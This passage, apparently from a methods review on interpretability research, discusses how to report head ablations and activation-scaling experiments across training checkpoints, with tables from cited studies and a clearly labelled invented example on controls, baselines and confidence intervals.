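The filter makes the remaining heads easier to interpret, but it also removes heads that changed the answer. A head that moves its attention to the first token may stop writing something unhelpful, which could be a real part of how the model improves. Reporting the results with and without the filter would be safer. The gain from the 16 heads is also somewhat inflated if they were chosen and tested on the same prompt.

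### Factors other than zero

None of these studies scales a component's output by several nonzero factors and tracks the effect through training. Olsson and colleagues deleted outputs, Rivière and Trott disabled query and key weights, and the others replaced activations or weights. Few of the studies described here report graded results from more than one stage of training. Park, Jeong and Kang do, using factors of 0.5 and 1.3, but they applied these factors to the original model at heads that appeared only after reinforcement learning.

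Dahiya and Blondin varied the strength of one intervention, at a single checkpoint. They found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished repeated names from new ones, and subtracted increasing amounts of it at Pythia-160M's low point. Accuracy fell steadily from 31.7% to 23.0%, whereas it should have risen if this direction had caused the wrong preference. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect. A single deletion would have supported the same conclusion, but the steady decline makes it less likely that the result was an accident of the strength chosen.

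The nearest thing to a full sweep is Gupta and colleagues' scaling of attention to the hint in six middle layers of two pretrained models. As in Wu and Summa's test of attention sinks, the factor redirects attention instead of scaling a component's output. The table shows how much the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer it suggested:

| Factor | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
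| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Both curves rise quickly below a factor of 1 and flatten above it. The result also depends on which layers are scaled. In OLMo, strengthening attention to the hint in the six layers below these reduced the hint's effect from 0.35 to 0.22.

Gupta and colleagues tried factors between 0.25 and 4 on the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, but they report the model's answers only at the factor that matched the other checkpoint's attention. We therefore can't compare the curves relating answers to attention on the hint across stages. Reinforcement learning may have made the models respond more steeply to that attention, or it may have moved them further along the same curve. Publishing the answers at every factor would help distinguish these explanations.

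### A table with useful controls

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used only deletion, but the results are a good model for reporting two checkpoints side by side. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories that sometimes contained a code word and later asked for it. During training, the outputs of four heads in the first layer became much more varied from one example to the next. Xu chose these heads for that reason, without using the results of any ablation, and then zeroed them. In the table, accuracy is the share of code words recalled and loss is on ordinary text:

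| Heads deleted | Accuracy, step 800 | Loss, step 800 | Accuracy, step 4,000 | Loss, step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 3.469 | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Four chosen heads | 39.6% | 3.567 | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four others in the layer | 98.2% | 3.511 | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| Random set in the layer | 98.4% | 3.509 | 83.1% | 1.754 |
| All 16 in the layer | 13.5% | 4.101 | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The loss columns make the case much stronger because they show that the two deletions did similar amounts of general damage. At step 4,000, deleting the four control heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.096, and deleting the four chosen heads raised it by 0.117. Deleting the chosen heads ruined recall, while deleting the control heads had no effect on accuracy, so general damage can't explain the difference. Deleting the whole layer shows how low accuracy can go, and deleting only the chosen heads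 caused nearly all of that drop.

The baseline row is just as important. Accuracy without deletion was 98.2% at step 800, 84.3% at step 4,000 and 99.5% at step 10,000. Deleting the four heads lowered it by 59, 69 and 82 percentage points. As a share of the baseline, the drop was 60%, 82% and 83%, so nearly all of its growth in percentage points after step 4,000 came from the higher starting point.

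Xu gives no confidence intervals. Sampling error is small, at most about 2 percentage points either way with 2,000 test examples, but it doesn't include variation between training runs. In a second run, the method picked four different heads in the last two layers. Deleting them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, and deleting the first run's four heads, which are in the first layer, lowered it to 25.1%. Xu concludes that both models use those first-layer heads. But the controls in the second run came from the last two layers, so deleting any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much.

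The paper gives two other baselines for the first run, about 50% at step 800 (in the text) and about 96% at step 4,000 (in a figure caption). A results table should list the prompts used for each number.

### What to report

Comparing effects across checkpoints requires a test that works at every checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues found that in a chat format, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B never gave in to hints, while its assistant version gave in 47.5% of the time. In plain text, the pretrained model gave in 75.1% of the time and the assistant version 58.4%. Further training appears to create the behaviour in chat format and reduce it in plain text, largely because the pretrained model can rarely answer questions in chat format. The prompts, their format and the baseline score at each checkpoint therefore belong in the report.

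Several training runs are better than one because the size and timing of effects vary between runs. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the second "John" to another name in nine runs of Pythia-160M, the logit difference at each run's low point rose by 0.58 to 1.51. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes and found that runs of the same size learned a task at very different steps, and some small models never learned it. Averaging all runs at step 2,000 would mix models that had learned the task with models that hadn't. A second comparison that aligns runs by the step at which each first succeeds avoids this.

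Prompts built from the same few sentence templates aren't independent, and intervals should reflect that. In Dahiya and Blondin's separately trained model, the gain of 0.180 had an interval of 0.110 to 0.248 when they resampled name pairs, but 0.004 to 0.362 when they also resampled templates. The wider interval barely excludes zero, and it still doesn't account for variation between training runs because it comes from only one.

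The table below is an invented example for one head that supports "Warsaw" over "London". The researcher chose the head at step 100,000 using separate prompts, then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints. The factor multiplies the head's output at the last position. Results are averages over five training runs, with 95% intervals computed by resampling runs and templates. The controls are heads from the same layer whose outputs have similar norms. Because norms drift during training, the last column gives the change in the norm of the residual stream just after the head.

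| Step | Factor | Warsaw's lead | Change | Change as share of baseline | Change with control heads | Stream length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.30 (−0.50 to −0.10) | −30% | −0.10 | −0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.05) | −15% | −0.05 | −0.4% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.30 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | +30% | 0.00 | +1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 2.80 | −1.20 (−1.50 to −0.90) | −30% | −0.20 | −11% |
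| 100,000 | 0.5 | 3.40 | −0.60 (−0.80 to −0.40) | −15% | −0.10 | −8% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 4.00 | – | – | – | – |
| 100,000 | 2 | 5.00 | +1.00 (0.60 to 1.40) | +25% | −0.30 | +26% |

The head supplied 30% of Warsaw's lead at both checkpoints, but the raw effect of deleting it went from −0.30 to −1.20, so reporting only raw effects would make it seem to have become four times as important. Late in training, doubling the head adds slightly less to the lead than deleting it removes, and doubling the control heads lowers the lead. Normalisation is a likely cause, since the stream is also 26% longer. The researcher could check this by repeating the measurements in that row with the divisors frozen.
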